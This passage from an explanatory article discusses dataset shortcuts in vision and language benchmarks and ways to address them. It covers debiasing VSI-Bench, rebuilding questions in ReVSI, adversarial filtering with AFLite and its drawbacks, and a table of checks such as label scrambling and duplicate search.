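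The filters targeted questions with predictable answers, so part of the drop in the blind score was to be expected. The gap between the two scores is more informative. It widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4. Automatically removing questions by bias score within each question type widened the gap to between 14.1 and 14.7 points. The gap widened clearly for the two models with the highest blind scores but hardly changed for several others.

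Other researchers already use the reduced set to check their results. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) reports that its two models scored 62.7 and 63.3 on VSI-Bench and 6.3 points lower on the debiased version, and takes this as evidence of genuine spatial understanding. But LLaVA-Video-7B lost 5.4 points even before fine-tuning, so a drop of about this size may only mean that the remaining questions are harder. *SpatialDuet* (2026) makes a better comparison by checking whether its system's lead over an older model shrinks on the debiased questions. It finds that the lead stays about the same.

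### Rebuilding the questions

Removing questions shrinks a benchmark and cannot correct wrong answers. *ReVSI* instead re-annotates 381 scenes and writes new questions. It adds objects that occur only once, which VSI-Bench left out, and questions about the combined number of two kinds of object. It drops objects of nearly fixed size, such as beds and toilets, and looks for unusual examples of others. *ReSTI* (2026) corrects the answers in a similar benchmark using the original measurements.

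Repairing VSI-Bench to make *ReVSI* changed which models scored best at counting. InternVL3.5-38B's score fell from 73.9 to 43.8, while Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 45.3 to 60.1. Some of this change comes from correcting the benchmark's answers rather than from removing shortcuts.

Rebuilding did not weaken every regularity. The frequent-answer baseline fell from 62.1 to 52.2 for counting and from 29.9 to 17.4 for object size, but it rose from 32.0 to 40.1 for distances. The makers had removed distances below one metre, which they considered too easy. This probably raised the baseline because the remaining distances differ less in relative terms, so one fixed guess is close to more of them.

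### Applying the procedure to photographs

Brown and colleagues looked only for shortcuts in text, but makers of face and object datasets could use the same procedure with a different restricted input. For an object dataset, they could cross-validate a classifier on patches of background alone and record the probability it assigns to the correct category for each patch. If that probability is 0.9 for an aeroplane photograph, the background is probably clear sky.

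The makers could keep that photograph and add others of clear skies with birds or kites in them, much as Torralba and Efros suggested for boats and water. The benchmark would then still include typical aeroplane pictures, which a recogniser ought to handle.

For pairs of faces, the classifier needs the surroundings from both photographs, because similar lighting in the two might reveal that they show the same person. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) uses pairs of sentences to show how a test on only one half of each pair can miss such a cue. The researchers planted a code word in each sentence so that only the two words together revealed the label. A model given both sentences could get every answer right, even though no model could beat chance with just one. If the makers of a face set find a cue shared by matching photographs, they can add pairs of different people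 photographed at the same event.

Benchmark makers could also apply simple filters, such as those of the V1-like model, to the whole photograph. A high bias score may then mean only that a car appears in a standard side view. Deleting all such photographs would leave a collection of unusual views. Makers would do better to add other views of the same objects, or to keep the photographs and report the filters' score as a baseline.

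Deleting photographs also fails when a regularity runs through the whole set. In the earlier example of ten people photographed in ten sessions, deleting every photograph that the brightness rule classifies correctly would leave only about eight of the 200. Grouping the folds by session would not work either. Each person appears in only one session, so the classifier would have no training examples of the people in the fifth fold. The benchmark's makers would have to photograph everyone again on another day.

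### Adversarial filtering

An older method, adversarial filtering, removes items that a classifier easily gets right. It doesn't require researchers to decide first which part of the input counts as a shortcut. *WinoGrande* (2019), a benchmark of common-sense questions, introduced one version, AFLite. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) then analysed AFLite and applied it to ImageNet and several language benchmarks.

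AFLite starts by training a strong network on a small sample of the data, which the researchers then set aside. The network turns every remaining item into a list of features. AFLite splits these items at random many times, each time training a simple, usually linear, classifier on one part and testing it on the other. Each item *i* gets a predictability score:

*p*(*i*) = (number of correct predictions for *i*) / (number of all predictions for *i*).

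AFLite removes a batch of the highest-scoring items above a set threshold. It repeats this on the remaining items until too few pass the threshold or the set has shrunk to a chosen size.

Le Bras and colleagues checked the filtering method AFLite on artificial data in which they had planted an easy cue in 75% of the items. AFLite removed most of the items with the cue. They also used it to filter ImageNet, keeping 40% of the photographs. The accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, the best network they tested, fell from 84.4% to 63.5% when they trained and tested it on the filtered data. Having fewer training photographs explains only a small part of the drop, since the network scored 78.8% after training on a random 40% of the photographs.

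After filtering, the best model's accuracy on SNLI, a benchmark about whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. The accuracy of a version that received only the second sentence fell from 72.0% to 48.5%, which is good evidence that filtering weakened at least one known shortcut. But human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, so some of the remaining items are harder or less clear.

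### Objections to filtering

Filtering may leave an unrepresentative set of items. In ImageNet's butterfly category, AFLite removed many similar pictures and kept more unusual ones, including a cocoon, so a system that recognises ordinary butterflies well could do badly on the filtered set. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the method may discard examples that are easy for legitimate reasons. VSI-Bench-Debiased is also unbalanced, because filtering removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. Its makers therefore released it as a separate test and not as a replacement for VSI-Bench.

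Filtering also raises the share of mislabelled items. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 photographs have wrong labels, and that the filter removes every photograph whose label a good classifier predicts. If the classifier recognises 95% of the correctly labelled photographs and gives the true category for all the mislabelled ones, 49 correctly labelled and 20 mislabelled photographs remain. The share of wrong labels rises from 2% to 29%, and a perfect recogniser would score 71%.

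In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four language benchmarks with AFLite, using features from 18 different models. On the two benchmarks with several human labels per item, filtering with stronger models left items on which people agreed less. The researchers could not tell whether these items were difficult, ambiguous or wrong.

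They also found that the ranking of models depended on which model had done the filtering. Nearly every model fell several places on items filtered with its own features. ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, shows a similar effect. Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) report in *ImageNet-Hard* that ResNet-50 scores 0.21% on ImageNet-A, compared with 1.75% for AlexNet, 2.69% for VGG-16 and 71% for CLIP, although ResNet-50 beats both AlexNet and VGG-16 on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

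Filtering a benchmark with several models is less unfair to any one of them, but it removes more questions because of lucky guesses. Asadi and colleagues delete every question that at least one of three models answers correctly without the image. If each question had four options and no cues, three models guessing independently would remove 1 − (3/4)³ = 58% of the questions. The method removed 75% of MMMU-Pro, which has four options, so lucky guesses could account for much of that loss.

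The same method probably left some questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer. Even when given the images, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining questions in the microscopy benchmark MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Asadi and colleagues therefore advise using the cleaned sets only to compare the models used to clean them.

Finally, a filtered set can have new regularities. Taesiri and colleagues found that objects in ImageNet-A tend to be in the centre of the picture. Enlarging each picture and keeping only the central part raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. A new method that had only learned to zoom in on the middle could therefore appear to recognise difficult objects. Brown and colleagues did not rerun their procedure on VSI-Bench-Debiased, and they recommend doing so before anyone releases a refined version.

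### The checks in order

Benchmark makers can start with checks for faults in the procedure that take little work, and leave checks that need new pictures until last. The first check is to scramble the labels and repeat the whole analysis, including any selection of features, as *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) advises. Several scrambled runs are better than one, because a single run can score above chance by luck. With two categories and 500 test photographs, the standard deviation of chance accuracy is about 2.2 percentage points. An example in *bioLeak* (2026), which describes a program for such audits, uses 50 runs.

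Shuffling the labels will usually not reveal duplicates. If the makers shuffle them picture by picture, two copies of a photograph get unrelated labels, and memorising one copy's label does not help predict the other's. The makers therefore need to search for duplicates separately, and should include near-copies such as cropped or recompressed versions.

| Check | Question it answers | What a positive result proves | What it misses |
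|---|---|---|---|
| Label scrambling | Do the labels leak through the training or scoring procedure? | A score reliably above chance proves that the procedure has a fault. | All regularities in the photographs |
| Duplicate search | Are any test pictures also in the training set? | A match proves that a system could get that picture right from memory. | Different pictures from the same session or event |
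| Pixel and simple-filter baselines | How high can a system with almost no invariance score? | A high score proves that other systems need no more invariance to score as high. | Which regularity is responsible, and any that the filters cannot detect |
| Background-only test | Do parts of the picture without the face or object reveal the label? | A score above chance proves that they do. | Whether other systems use the background, and regularities in the object's position or pose |
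| Controlled variation | Does a system still recognise objects when their position, size and pose vary more? | A fall to chance proves that the system cannot cope with that variation after the training it had. | Kinds of variation that the makers left out, and differences between rendered pictures and photographs |
| Second dataset | Does a system do as well on pictures that other people collected? | A large drop proves that the first score does not predict performance on the second set. | Whether shortcuts, harder pictures or different labelling caused the drop, and regularities that both sets share |
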